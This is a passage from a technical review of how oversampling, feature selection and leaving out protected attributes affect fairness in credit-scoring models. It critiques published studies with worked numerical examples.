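The errors in the PDs can also differ by group. In the cut-off example, full balancing raises the average PD from 6.1% to 31.5% in group A and from 11.9% to 47.1% in group B, so it overstates risk by 25 percentage points in group A and 35 in group B. This difference comes from the same shift that changes the number of refusals, and the undersampling formula removes it for both groups. SMOTE distorts PDs less evenly, and one group may have more of its repayers where the artificial defaulters are densest. A single recalibration curve can't correct this, because it gives applicants with the same PD the same corrected value, whatever their group. Intharah and colleagues suggest that oversampling could increase disparities by affecting calibration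 differently in each group, but they cite no measurements of this. A lender would have to check calibration in each group on data with the natural default rate.

### What experiments on credit data found

Raimundo presented the broadest test of how oversampling affects gender gaps in credit at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop. The test used the Home Credit, PAKDD, Taiwan card and German Credit datasets. It compared SMOTE, ADASYN and two variants of SMOTE that concentrate on the border between the classes, each with logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. For each combination, Raimundo measured the difference in approval rates between women and men, first among all applicants and then among good payers only.

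*Measuring fairness of synthetic oversampling on credit datasets* reports in its abstract that oversampling affected both fairness and predictive performance more with weak classifiers than with strong ones. That fits the earlier evidence that balancing mainly changes simple models. The abstract also warns that oversampling may amplify or create bias. The results appear only as charts, so the size of the effects is hard to judge. The study also removed every categorical feature except gender, so the models could use gender directly but lacked facts that a lender would normally use, such as the type of housing. Nobody can recover an applicant's sex from the German Credit data, which leaves three usable datasets.

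The design's one real strength is that Raimundo ran the comparison both with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 and with a cut-off chosen for each model to best separate good and bad payers. Few other studies of this question do anything similar.

Tunc (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in a student thesis, *Investigating the Impact of Synthetic Data Balancing Techniques on Fairness*. Tunc trained logistic regression and boosted trees on public credit data and found that both SMOTE and ADASYN reduced disparities between men and women. The two methods improved predictions modestly for logistic regression and hardly at all for boosted trees.

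Dablain and colleagues found both patterns in one paper. They trained support vector machines and logistic regression on three datasets and averaged the absolute gaps between the sexes in the two error rates. These are the results for support vector machines, in percentage points:

| Dataset | No resampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| Adult (income) | 18.9 | 30.9 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 20.2 | 21.8 |

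SMOTE halved the gap in the German Credit data and greatly widened it in the income data. The German Credit result is weak evidence, even apart from the miscoded sex variable. The smaller group includes only 109 bad payers, so the gap in rates of missed defaults alone has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same people is more precise, but the paper gives no confidence intervals for the change.

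In *Analyzing Data Bias through Data Augmentation*, Porphirio, dos Santos and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of group shares on its own. Using the Taiwan card data, they oversampled only defaulters who were single women with a high-school education. The 21,000 training records included 154 of these defaulters, and one version of the experiment raised the number to about 5,000. They then compared six linear models with boosted trees and a non-linear support vector machine.

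After rebalancing, the linear models flagged women as defaulters much more often. The gap between the sexes was largest in a perceptron (a simple neural network) trained with SMOTE, at 24 percentage points in the share of people flagged and 26 points in the share of defaulters caught. In logistic regression, a high-school education rose from the 27th most important feature to the second. Including sex made that model's predictions worse, since they improved when the researchers shuffled that column at random. Boosted trees and the non-linear support vector machine barely changed.

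No lender would oversample like this, and Porphirio and colleagues present it as a stress test. It shows that a linear model can spread a distortion in one small subgroup to all women, because it has one weight for sex and one for education, whereas decision trees can confine the change to the subgroup. The oversampling also changed the number of refusals. False rejections rose for both sexes, and some of that increase would have happened whichever defaulters the researchers had copied, because expanding the subgroup to 5,000 would raise the default rate in the training data from 22% to about 37%.

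Outside credit, Intharah and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed and found five studies that measured disparities between groups with and without oversampling. Four found smaller disparities after oversampling, and one found mixed effects. All five were in health care, where a positive prediction often brings a patient extra attention, whereas in lending a prediction of default brings a refusal. AI agents also screened the records from titles and abstracts, with no second screener. Intharah and colleagues treat the question as unsettled, which seems right.

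### Balancing classes and groups together

Several methods are meant to avoid these side effects by taking group membership into account. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies, 2021) introduced the best known of these, Fair-SMOTE. Fair-SMOTE divides the training data into four cells, such as male repayers, male defaulters, female repayers and female defaulters. It then adds artificial records to the three smaller cells until all four are the same size, with each artificial record built from a real record and its two nearest neighbours in the same cell.

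Fair-SMOTE then trains a logistic regression, switches the sex of every person in the data, and deletes the records of anyone whose prediction changes. This removed 6% of the records in each of German Credit and the Taiwan data, and 17% in Home Credit. The procedure does not check whether labels are right, although Chakraborty and colleagues describe the deleted records as having biased labels. If the model gives any weight to sex, these records will mostly be borderline cases, with predictions near the cut-off.

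Dablain and colleagues' method, Fair Oversampling, equalises the numbers of defaulters and repayers within each group but lets the groups differ in size. To create artificial defaulters for the group that needs more of them, it searches for neighbours among defaulters from both groups. They mix the groups because they found that blurring the difference between them reduced bias. However, the paper's pseudo-code searches only within the group, so it is unclear which version produced the results. *Fair Oversampling Technique using Heterogeneous Clusters* (2023) also creates records that mix features from different groups or classes, to prevent overfitting when a combination of group and class contains very few real people.

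The next table applies these methods to the 10,000 borrowers from the earlier count. Its last two rows assume that the model uses group membership and learns the training data perfectly, and that artificial records resemble real ones.

| | Untreated | Random oversampling | Fair Oversampling | Fair-SMOTE (before deletions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's share of records | 30% | 39.5% | 28.9% | 50% |
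| Default rate in training data, A | 3.6% | 41.3% | 50% | 50% |
| Default rate in training data, B | 8.3% | 63.3% | 50% | 50% |
| True PD above which the model refuses, A | 50% | 5% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| True PD above which the model refuses, B | 50% | 5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

**Balancing the classes within each group amounts to giving each group its own cut-off, equal to that group's average default rate.** An applicant with a true default probability of 6% would be refused in group A, where the average is lower, and approved in group B, where it is higher. This explains why such methods reliably narrow gaps between groups, and it raises the same legal questions as openly setting different cut-offs. If the model doesn't use group membership, it can only approximate the two cut-offs through features that differ between the groups, so the effect will be weaker.

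Fair-SMOTE would also need 26 artificial records for each real defaulter in group B, increasing their number from 250 to 6,750. Equalising only the group sizes would also change the overall default rate. If the lender undersampled group A to 3,000 borrowers, as *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) does with the majority group in US mortgage data, the rate would rise from 5% to 6%.

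On German Credit, Fair Oversampling reduced the average gap for support vector machines to 3.1 points, compared with 5.3 for SMOTE, with almost the same balanced accuracy (70.0% against 70.6%). For logistic regression, the gap was 10.8 points without resampling, 8.7 with SMOTE and 5.6 with Fair Oversampling. The doubts about that dataset apply to all of these differences.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested Fair-SMOTE on three credit datasets with logistic regression. The table shows their results converted to the error rates used here, assuming the coding of good and bad payers that best fits the reported accuracies. The last column is their average of the gaps between men and women in the two error rates.

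| Dataset and model | Repayers refused | Defaulters approved | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, untreated | 6% | 81% | 11 points |
| German Credit, Fair-SMOTE | 38% | 36% | 5 points |
| Taiwan cards, untreated | 7% | 75% | 5 points |
| Taiwan cards, Fair-SMOTE | 26% | 42% | 2 points |
| Home Credit, untreated | 18% | 69% | 7 points |
| Home Credit, Fair-SMOTE | 18% | 67% | 3 points |

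The gaps shrink in every dataset, but in the first two the model also rejects several times as many reliable borrowers. A lender might reasonably accept 26% false rejections in the Taiwan data to catch more defaulters, but it could have made the same trade-off by lowering the untreated model's cut-off. The paper doesn't report what the gap would then have been. The error rates hardly change in Home Credit, which should make the comparison fairer, but at least one of the reported figures must be wrong. The paper also reports that accuracy fell from 86% to 75% there, which can't happen on the same test data if both error rates stay the same or improve.

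The best evidence that Fair-SMOTE does more than change the number of refusals comes from the Adult census income dataset. With logistic regression, SMOTE identified 70% of high earners and Fair-SMOTE identified 71%, and both wrongly flagged 25% of other people. But the gap between men and women in the share of high earners identified was 37 percentage points with SMOTE and 2 points with Fair-SMOTE. *Continuous Fair SMOTE* (Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) reports a similar result for models that learn from a continuous stream of records. On a second census income dataset, its group-aware method identified more high earners than ordinary streaming SMOTE and cut the gap between the sexes from 9.0 to 1.3 points.

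In *Fair for a few*, Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) asked whether balancing only the classes or only the groups is enough. One of their datasets is labelled as credit card fraud, but it has 307,511 rows and 8.07% positives, the same as Home Credit's loan data, so the positives are probably defaults. Without class balancing, logistic regression, random forests and support vector machines flagged nobody, and balancing only the groups (men and women) didn't help. With class balancing, all three flagged men and women at nearly equal rates, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.07. Balancing the groups too gave ratios between 0.99 and 1.05.

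The design of Yalcin and colleagues' study nearly guaranteed that balancing the groups would seem to add nothing. They balanced the classes within each sex, so men and women had equal default rates in the balanced data. They also seem to have tested the models on balanced data, since the paper reports that about 60% of the people these models flagged were true positives. At a default rate of 8%, models with the same error rates would reach only about 12%. Equal flagging rates on a test set with equal default rates are weak evidence about real applicants.

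They also propose searching for the best mix of classes and groups instead of fully balancing either. They tested this on synthetic bank-account fraud data, choosing the mix using test sets of 1,000 records, which would contain about 11 frauds at the natural rate of 1.1%. In the first round of the search, five models flagged older and younger customers at almost equal rates, with ratios from 0.96 to 1.00. On a much larger test set, the same models' ratios ranged from 0.23 to 0.88, so the search had mostly fitted the mix to chance variation in the small test sets.

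### Group cut-offs against SMOTE

If group-aware balancing works by moving each group's cut-off, a lender could set the cut-offs directly. Gittlin (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation*, compared the two approaches on the Taiwan card data, using sex as the group. He set aside 12.5% of the training data to choose a cut-off for each sex, and tested the models with five-fold cross-validation. The table gives balanced accuracy.

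| Treatment | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, standard cut-off | 0.603 | 0.657 |
| SMOTE, standard cut-off | 0.650 | 0.674 |
| Original data, group cut-offs | 0.687 | 0.709 |
| SMOTE, group cut-offs | 0.663 | 0.676 |

Group cut-offs outperformed SMOTE by 0.037 and 0.035. They also gave better results for whichever sex had the lower balanced accuracy. With logistic regression, that lower figure was 0.683 using group cut-offs and 0.643 using SMOTE. Combining the two methods worked less well than using group cut-offs alone, which suggests that SMOTE's artificial records damaged the ranking.

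Gittlin concludes that separate cut-offs for each group are the better remedy, but the experiment can't show that separating the groups helped, because it has no baseline with one tuned cut-off for everybody. All the models with group cut-offs used tuned ones, and all the others used the standard cut-off. Most of the gain probably came from tuning. In Intharah and colleagues' benchmark, a single tuned cut-off beat SMOTE by about 0.04 on G-mean, a closely related measure, without using groups. Gittlin also ran SMOTE separately for men and women, so the SMOTE models already had something like group cut-offs built in.

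Balanced accuracy is a poor measure of fairness. Suppose a model approves 90% of reliable men and refuses 50% of male defaulters, but approves 60% of reliable women and refuses 80% of female defaulters. Balanced accuracy is 70% for both sexes, although a reliable woman is four times as likely to be refused as a reliable man.

### How much of the conflict comes from the cut-off

Much of rebalancing's effect on differences between groups probably comes from the model flagging more people. Most of these studies compare an untreated model that flags few people with a rebalanced model that flags many, often using a cut-off of 0.5 for both. In Chakraborty and colleagues' results for the Adult dataset, SMOTE raised the share of high earners identified from 42% to 70% and the share of other people wrongly flagged from 7% to 25%. The model therefore labelled more than twice as many people as high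 earners. The difference between the rates at which it gave men and women that label grew from 21 to 33 percentage points, while the ratio between those rates hardly changed. A lower cut-off could have had roughly the same effect without any artificial data.

Cut-offs don't explain the difference between SMOTE and Fair-SMOTE on Adult, where the overall error rates matched, or the way linear models spread a change in one subgroup to all women. Some of the conflict also comes from the data. Rebalancing adds high earners in Adult and bad payers in German Credit, so its effects on the two datasets could differ even in a perfect experiment. None of these studies reports how much ordinary SMOTE changes the gap in lending at a fixed approval rate, so a lender has no good reason to expect SMOTE itself to make its decisions fairer or less fair.

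A better experiment would train every model on the same past loans and test it on data with the natural default rate. It would choose each model's cut-off so that all of them approve the same share of applicants, for example 80%, 85% and 90%, and then compare error rates by group. Each possible cause needs its own comparison:

| Comparison at equal approval rates | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|
| Untreated model at 0.5 and at the chosen approval rate | Number of refusals |
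| Random oversampling, with and without weights that restore each group's original share | Group shares |
| SMOTE with neighbours from any group and from the same group only | Mixing of groups |
| One recalibration curve and a separate curve for each group | Calibration that differs by group |
| One tuned cut-off and a separate cut-off for each group | Separating the groups |

Researchers should run all of these experiments with both logistic regression and boosted trees, since rebalancing seems to affect weak models more. They would need loan data that reliably records group membership, so they could not use German Credit to compare applicants by sex.

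Testing every model on the same people makes small changes easier to detect. The smaller group in the audit example has 768 repayers and 32 defaulters. If two models disagree about 5% of the repayers, the 95% margin of error for the change in the false rejection rate is at most 1.6 points, about half of what it would be with separate samples. If they disagree about 5% of the defaulters, the margin for the change in missed defaults is still 7.7 points. Researchers would need about 480 defaulters from the smaller group to reduce that to 2 points, which means sampling about 12,000 of the group's borrowers at a default rate of 4%.

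## Selecting features by predictive value

Rare defaults also limit how many features a model can use. An old rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have at least ten defaulters per feature, so a lender with 500 defaulters could use about 50. Credit bureaus can supply hundreds, so lenders rank features such as income, time in the current job and past late payments by how well they predict default, and keep the best ones. They usually rank them using all applicants together, so the ranking mostly reflects how well each feature predicts default in the largest group.

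### Scoring one feature at a time

The traditional method in credit scoring divides each feature into bands and compares repayers with defaulters in each band. If band *i* contains a share *g<sub>i</sub>* of all repayers and a share *b<sub>i</sub>* of all defaulters, its weight of evidence (WoE) and the feature's information value (IV) are

$$\text{WoE}_i = \ln\frac{g_i}{b_i}, \qquad \text{IV} = \sum_i (g_i - b_i)\,\text{WoE}_i$$

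The table works this out for 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 500 defaulted.

| Years in current job | Repayers | Defaulters | WoE | Contribution to IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 1,900 (20%) | 175 (35%) | −0.56 | 0.084 |
| 1 to 5 | 3,800 (40%) | 200 (40%) | 0 | 0 |
| Over 5 | 3,800 (40%) | 125 (25%) | 0.47 | 0.071 |

The information value (IV) is about 0.15. By a common rule of thumb, modellers drop features with an IV below 0.02 and consider those between 0.1 and 0.3 moderately useful. They are suspicious of values above 0.5 because the feature may contain information recorded after the default, such as calls from a debt collector.

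Modellers often replace each value of a feature with the weight of evidence (WoE) for its band. A band's log-odds of repayment equal the log-odds for all borrowers plus the band's WoE, so a logistic regression can use the new values even when risk rises and falls irregularly across the bands.

Statistical tests are another way to score features. They give a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference between defaulters and repayers if the feature were unrelated to default. Three common selectors in the software library scikit-learn use such tests. SelectKBest and SelectPercentile keep the highest-scoring features, up to a fixed number or a fixed percentage of the total. SelectFpr keeps every feature with a p-value below a threshold, usually 5%.

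The "Fpr" in SelectFpr stands for false positive rate, which here means the share of useless features that pass the test by chance, about five in every hundred at the usual threshold. SelectFpr doesn't use the classifier's errors, so it does not directly limit how many people the model wrongly flags.

### Choosing a set of features

*A Hybrid Feature Selection Method to Improve Performance* (2014) distinguishes three approaches. Filters, such as IV and the scikit-learn selectors, evaluate features without using the classifier. Wrappers train the classifier on different sets of features and compare the results. Embedded methods select features while training the classifier.

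Filters that score features one at a time can't detect duplication. Monthly and annual income would both score well, although the second adds nothing to the first. A wrapper can detect this, but it can't try every combination. The Taiwan credit card data have 23 features, which form 8.4 million possible sets. Stepwise selection instead starts with no features, adds whichever one improves the model most, and repeats this until no addition helps enough. That requires at most 276 models for the Taiwan data, but it can miss two features that are useful only together.

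The most common embedded method is the L1 penalty, which adds the total size of the weights *w<sub>j</sub>* to the average log loss:

$$\text{average log loss} + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

A weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero would reduce the loss faster than the penalty grows. Raising λ therefore removes more features. When two features carry nearly the same information, the method tends to keep only one, and small changes in the data can change which one it keeps.

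With boosted trees, modellers often rank features by SHAP values instead. For each applicant, SHAP assigns every feature a share of the difference between the applicant's predicted PD and the average predicted PD. A feature's share is the average change in the prediction when its value is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Modellers then rank the features by the average absolute size of their shares across all applicants.

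### How an overall ranking can fail a small group

Suppose a lender has 20,000 past borrowers, and 1,000 of them belong to group B. Most of group B rent their homes and have short credit files. In this group, 600 people have a good rent history and default at a rate of 5%, while 400 have a poor one and default at a rate of 22.5%. The other 19,000 borrowers, group A, are mostly homeowners. Their old rent records also split 60:40 between good and poor, but their default rate is 5% either way.

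Without rent history, the model gives everyone in group B the same PD of 12%. At a cut-off of 10%, it rejects the whole group, including the 880 people who would repay. With rent history, it can approve the 600 safer borrowers. It still rejects 310 people who would repay, but the false rejection rate falls from 100% to 35%.

The lender could easily drop this feature, because 95% of the borrowers in its ranking are people for whom rent history predicts nothing:

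| Score for rent history | Group B only | All 20,000 borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Information value | 0.68 | 0.007 |
| p-value | Below 0.000001 | 0.007 |
| Average size of SHAP value | 4.4 percentage points | 0.42 percentage points |

(The SHAP figures are for a model with two features, rent history and the length of the credit file, which is short for everyone in group B and long for everyone in group A.)

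An IV of 0.007 is well below the usual minimum of 0.02, so an IV filter would drop rent history. SelectKBest would also drop it if enough other features scored higher. SelectFpr would keep it, since even the p-value for all borrowers is below 5%. An L1 penalty dilutes the feature's value in the same way as the SHAP ranking. If the model already gives group A a PD of 5% and group B a PD of 12%, the benefit of moving the weight on rent history away from zero is one-twentieth as large across all borrowers as in group B alone.

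The lender wouldn't lose much by dropping the feature. It gains $600 on each repaid loan and loses $5,400 on each default, which implies a 10% cut-off. Refusing the 600 safer borrowers costs it $180,000, or about 3% of total profit. A modeller looking only at overall performance might accept that loss for a simpler model.

Keeping the feature may not be enough either. A logistic regression with one weight for rent history applies that weight to both groups. The best single weight would give group B's good and poor payers PDs of 11.3% and 13.1%, so the lender would still refuse them all. The lender would need a separate scorecard for people with short credit files, a term that combines rent history with file length, or a model such as boosted trees that can learn the combination.

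A modeller can find such features by repeating the ranking within each group. A feature as strong as rent history would stand out even among 250 borrowers with 30 defaults, but a weaker one might not. For example, if 60% of repayers but 45% of defaulters had some favourable characteristic, a sample of that size would typically give a p-value of about 0.12.

### Experiments with larger and smaller feature sets

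The rent example suggests that adding features can make a model both fairer and more accurate. In *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, Zhang and Harman (2021) ran a broad set of experiments and found that adding features improved fairness by an average of 38% and also improved accuracy. Adding training data did not improve fairness, and could reduce it further when the model had too few features. This also fits the rent example, since data on a million more borrowers without rent records would only give the lender a more precise estimate of group B's average default rate of 12%.

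The 38% improvement is an average, so some features may not help. The improvement depends on how the researchers measure fairness and which features they add, and a new feature could mostly improve predictions for the larger group.

Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, collected 37 pipelines, each a sequence of data preparation steps followed by a classifier, and removed one step at a time. They replaced steps that convert categories to numbers instead of removing them, because the pipelines could not run without them. After retraining, they compared how many people in each group had gained or lost a favourable prediction.

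Such results can be hard to interpret, as in one German Credit pipeline that used SelectKBest to choose six features and principal component analysis (PCA) to compress the data into two combined features. The approval rate for women was 11.7 percentage points lower than for men without these steps and 0.5 points higher with them. Biswas and Rajan attribute most of this change to SelectKBest, because it changed the prediction from good to bad credit for 3.6% of men and only 1.1% of women.

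There are several reasons to doubt that selecting features made this model fairer:

- The code joins the six selected features to the two combined ones. Removing SelectKBest therefore seems to leave a model with only two inputs, so the test measures the effect of adding six features.
- The percentages correspond to about seven men and one woman in a test set of 300, and the coding error in German Credit means that the "women" probably include single men.
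- The benchmark's two pipelines with this combination of steps had accuracies of 64% and 66%. Approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time.

In a more systematic test, Biswas and Rajan added one preprocessing step at a time to classifiers that otherwise had none, using German Credit, the Adult income data, bank marketing data and the COMPAS data on reoffending. SelectKBest and SelectPercentile made many of the classifiers less fair on every dataset except COMPAS, while SelectFpr had little or no effect. They attribute the difference to SelectFpr removing fewer features, which is plausible, since it would also have kept rent history. But because the selectors kept different numbers of features, the test doesn't establish whether SelectFpr chooses better ones. Resampling affected fairness more than feature selection did, and it increased unfairness on three of the four datasets.

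How modellers handle missing data also affects which features they select. In two pipelines that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic, deleting every record with a missing value introduced bias, while filling the gaps with averages or common values did less harm. About 20% of the records had a gap, and other research suggests that gaps are often more common in minority groups. Modellers often discard features with many missing values before ranking the rest. A lender could lose rent history this way, because it would be blank for many homeowners.

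### How stable the effects are

Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested whether dropping features has the same effect when the data change slightly. For each of six datasets, they estimated a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Often an arrow in either direction fits the data, as with sex and occupation in the Adult dataset. The researchers generated artificial datasets from the possible graphs and trained models on them with and without certain features.

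They measured the gap between the shares of high-earning men and high-earning women whom a logistic regression identified as high earners. Under one graph, dropping working hours and marital status widened the gap by 15 percentage points, while dropping education, relationship and age narrowed it by up to 13 points. Under an equivalent graph, with the arrow between sex and occupation reversed, every set of features they dropped narrowed the gap, again by up to 13 points.

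The opposite results probably come from imperfect equations and chance variation, although they seem to show that the right choice of features depends on an unknowable fact about causes. In statistical theory, equivalent graphs allow the same patterns of correlation, so both graphs would generate the same kind of data if the researchers' equations fitted perfectly. The researchers also searched for the most contradictory pairs, which would magnify the effects of poor fit and chance. The experiment is better evidence that the effect is fragile than that causes determine it.

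The next table shows more changes in the gap, in percentage points, for logistic regression on the Adult data. SelectPercentile kept the top 10% of features, which is only one of Adult's ten.

| Selector | Original data | Artificial data, largest increase | Artificial data, largest decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelectKBest | 0 | +23 | −8 |
| SelectFpr | 0 | +10 | −1 |
| SelectPercentile | −2 | +29 | −44 |

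The model's F1 fell by 0.5 along with the 44-point decrease, so the decrease is not a success. When a model identifies hardly any high earners, the gap between men and women can only be small. On the original versions of all six datasets, the three selectors changed the gap by between −2 and +5 points. With decision trees and support vector machines, SelectKBest changed it by at most 6 points, even on the artificial data.

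None of the six datasets concerns loan default. A lender should use several samples or years of its own loans to test the effect of dropping a feature, especially if its model is a logistic regression.

### Removing features from a mortgage model

In *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, Dalia Atif and Paolo Giudici removed features one at a time from models of mortgage decisions. They used 446,902 applications made in New York State in 2017, of which lenders denied 18.4%. The models predicted denial because the data don't record default. The models had 13 features, excluding race, which the researchers used only to measure fairness. The smaller racial group made up 9.4% of applicants.

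Their fairness score ranks all applicants by the size of the model's prediction error and compares how each group's errors accumulate along the ranking. A score of 1 means the two groups' errors accumulate identically. They also calculated a disparity statistic that corrects for the groups' unequal sizes, where higher values mean a larger difference. The table shows the results after they removed loan purpose and retrained each model.

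| Model | Fairness score | Corrected disparity | Change in ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.663 → 0.690 | 78.6 → 137.4 | −0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.671 → 0.754 | 19.4 → 40.9 | −0.054 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.657 → 0.670 | 72.7 → 93.6 | −0.051 |
| Neural network | 0.656 → 0.673 | 70.3 → 90.0 | −0.056 |

Removing loan purpose raised the corrected disparity in all four models, which suggests that it made them less fair. Atif and Giudici nevertheless conclude that removing it considerably improves fairness but reduces predictive performance. Their own simulation is a reason to trust the corrected disparity. When they added random noise to a logistic regression's predictions for a 10% minority, the model became less reliable for that group. The corrected disparity correctly rose from 0.2 to 14.2, but the fairness score wrongly improved from 0.586 to 0.718.

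The same problem affects the ranking of the models. Random forest had the best fairness score on the full data and gradient boosting came third. After the researchers undersampled the larger racial group to equalise the group sizes, gradient boosting came first and random forest last. All four scores also rose, from about 0.66 to around 0.8. On the corrected measure, random forest had the smallest disparity both before and after undersampling. The new order therefore reflects the score's sensitivity to group sizes more than differences in the models' fairness. Group size was not the only change, since the researchers also retuned every model and the share of denials rose to 24.2%.

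Class weighting further complicates the comparison, because on the full data the random forest used balanced class weights and the logistic regression used none. The reported gaps and ratios between the groups imply that logistic regression predicted denial for about 0.1% of the larger group and 1.6% of the smaller one, compared with about 30% and 51% for random forest. Logistic regression had the smallest gap in predicted denials largely because it predicted so few.

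Removing one feature at a time can also make important features look unimportant. If two features carry the same information, removing either one changes little because the retrained model relies on the other, even though removing both would make its predictions much worse.

### How resampling and selection interact

Resampling can change which features appear useful, depending on the selection method. Suppose the loan number is even for 54% of a lender's 500 defaulters and 50% of its 9,500 repayers. The difference is due to chance, and its p-value of 0.08 is too high to pass a test at the 5% level. If the lender duplicates defaulters' records until there are 9,500, the percentages stay the same, but the test counts each copy as a separate borrower. The p-value then falls below one in a million, and SelectFpr keeps a useless feature. The IV stays at 0.006 because it depends only on the percentages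 within each class.

Undersampling, by contrast, raises p-values. In the rent example, 1,070 of the 20,000 borrowers defaulted. If the lender kept only 1,070 repayers, the typical p-value for rent history would rise from 0.007 to about 0.05, and whether the feature passed would depend on which repayers were randomly chosen.

SMOTE can also make a flexible model treat useless features as informative. An artificial defaulter lies between two real ones, so its values tend to be less extreme. If a feature has no influence on which defaulters count as neighbours, its variance among the artificial defaulters is two-thirds of its variance among the real ones. A decision tree could then use average values of that feature to predict default.

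These distortions may be small in practice. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* compared SHAP rankings for boosted trees trained on German Credit with and without SMOTE and found a rank correlation of 0.96 across 48 features. But to balance that dataset, SMOTE needs to add only about 1.3 artificial bad payers for each real one, compared with 18 at a default rate of 5%. Much heavier oversampling can reorder the ranking, as it did for logistic regression in Porphirio and colleagues' stress test.

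Features can be selected before or after resampling, and there are arguments for either order. Selecting first removes irrelevant features that would otherwise influence which defaulters SMOTE treats as neighbours. Resampling first can help a wrapper that scores models by accuracy, because without resampling every set of features may produce a model that predicts no defaults and is 95% accurate. Scoring the models by ROC-AUC solves that problem more simply. *A Framework for Designing and Evaluating Solar Flare Forecasting Systems* (2020) describes a 2017 comparison of both orders, with nine selection methods, six resampling methods and 35 datasets, in which neither order was consistently better.

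Both steps must use only the training data, whichever order a lender chooses. Suppose a lender tests 200 useless features at the 5% significance level on all its loans, including those in the test set. About ten will pass because they happen to match the outcomes in that data, so the model will perform better on the test set than on new borrowers. Intharah and colleagues found the same kind of leakage in many applications of resampling.

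A safer procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside test data with the natural default rate.
2. Within each training fold, calculate the bands, WoE values and p-values on the original class mix, and select the features.
3. Resample that fold if necessary, train the model, and evaluate it on the untouched validation fold.
4. Count how often each feature is selected across the folds. If resampling came before selection, repeat the selection without it and investigate any feature that appears in only one of the two lists.
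5. Rank the discarded features again within each group that has enough defaulters. Put any promising ones back, and compare false rejection rates by group at the same overall approval rate.

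## Leaving out protected attributes and their proxies

Lenders leave out some features, above all race and sex, however well they predict default. A model trained without these attributes, called a blind model, can still treat women and men very differently, and treating them identically can also be a mistake. Many people nonetheless assume that a blind model must be fair. In 2019 the web entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson tweeted that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not consider gender, according to MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019). New York's financial regulator found no violation of fair lending law, as INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*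 notes.

### What a blind model can get wrong

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for loans and their other features are identical, but 8% of the women and 12% of the men would default. A model that doesn't use gender gives everyone a probability of default (PD) of 10%.

| Cut-off | Blind model | Model that uses sex |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Refuses everyone | Approves women, refuses men |
| 11% | Approves everyone | Approves women, refuses men |

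At a cut-off of 9%, the blind model rejects 920 women who would repay. If the lender gains $540 on a repaid loan and loses $5,460 on a default, it breaks even at a 9% default risk, and rejecting the women also loses it $60,000 of profit. At a cut-off of 11%, the blind model instead benefits the men, whom an informed lender would refuse.

The usual fairness measures rank the two models in this example differently. At the 9% cut-off, the blind model has equal approval rates and equal false rejection rates, since it rejects every reliable borrower of either sex. Using sex would leave the false rejection rate at 100% for men and cut it to 0% for women, which is the largest gap possible. But the model that uses sex is better calibrated within groups, because the blind model's PD of 10% is too high for the women and too low for the men.

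The size of the error depends on the proportion of women in the training data. If 20% of past borrowers were women, the blind PD would be 11.2%, much closer to the men's true rate. If two-thirds were women, it would be 9.3%.

A blind model can also infer the missing attribute from the remaining features. Suppose that the same 2,000 people differ in where they live and whether they rent, and that neither fact affects default once sex is known.

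| | Applicants | Women | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| City renters | 500 | 400 | 8.8% |
| City owners | 500 | 100 | 11.2% |
| Rural renters | 500 | 100 | 11.2% |
| Rural owners | 500 | 400 | 8.8% |

Women make up half of the city applicants and half of the renters, so neither feature alone predicts sex. A logistic regression with one weight for each feature would still predict a 10% default rate for everyone. Boosted trees can learn from the two features in combination and would predict the correct default rate for each of the four types of applicant. At a cut-off of 9%, they would approve 80% of the women and 20% of the men, even without sex as an input.

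Reconstruction helps women here because they repay better. In a group that defaults more often, it would raise the PDs of reliable borrowers because they resemble other members of the group. A real blind model usually recovers part of the attribute and averages over the rest. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) cites research in which women received lower credit scores than men with identical risk profiles. Averaging would produce this gap if women repay better than their other features suggest.

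### Gender in fintech lending

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, used the Home Credit data to measure the effects of excluding gender from lending models. They trained logistic regression and machine-learning models under three sets of rules and compared the results for women, men and the lender.

| Example | May the lender collect gender? | May the model use it for individual decisions? |
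|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | No |
| United States (non-mortgage loans) | No | No |

In a study Ovchinnikov summarised in INSEAD Knowledge, banning gender multiplied the study's measure of discrimination by nearly 2.8 and lowered profit by about 0.25%. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* reports that, in one simulation, letting the model use gender cut women's rejection rate by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged. For example, a model that had refused 20% of women would now refuse 10 to 14%. Profit also rose slightly, so the additional loans to women were probably good on the whole.

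The 2.8-fold increase is harder to interpret. Kelley and colleagues compared the shares of approved women and approved men who repaid. These shares can differ even when the lender has perfect PDs and applies one cut-off to everybody. In the earlier example with four cut-offs, 96.1% of approved applicants in group A would repay at the 15% cut-off, against 94.4% in group B. The size of the gap is also unclear from the ratio alone, since the gap could have grown from 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points or from 5 to 14.

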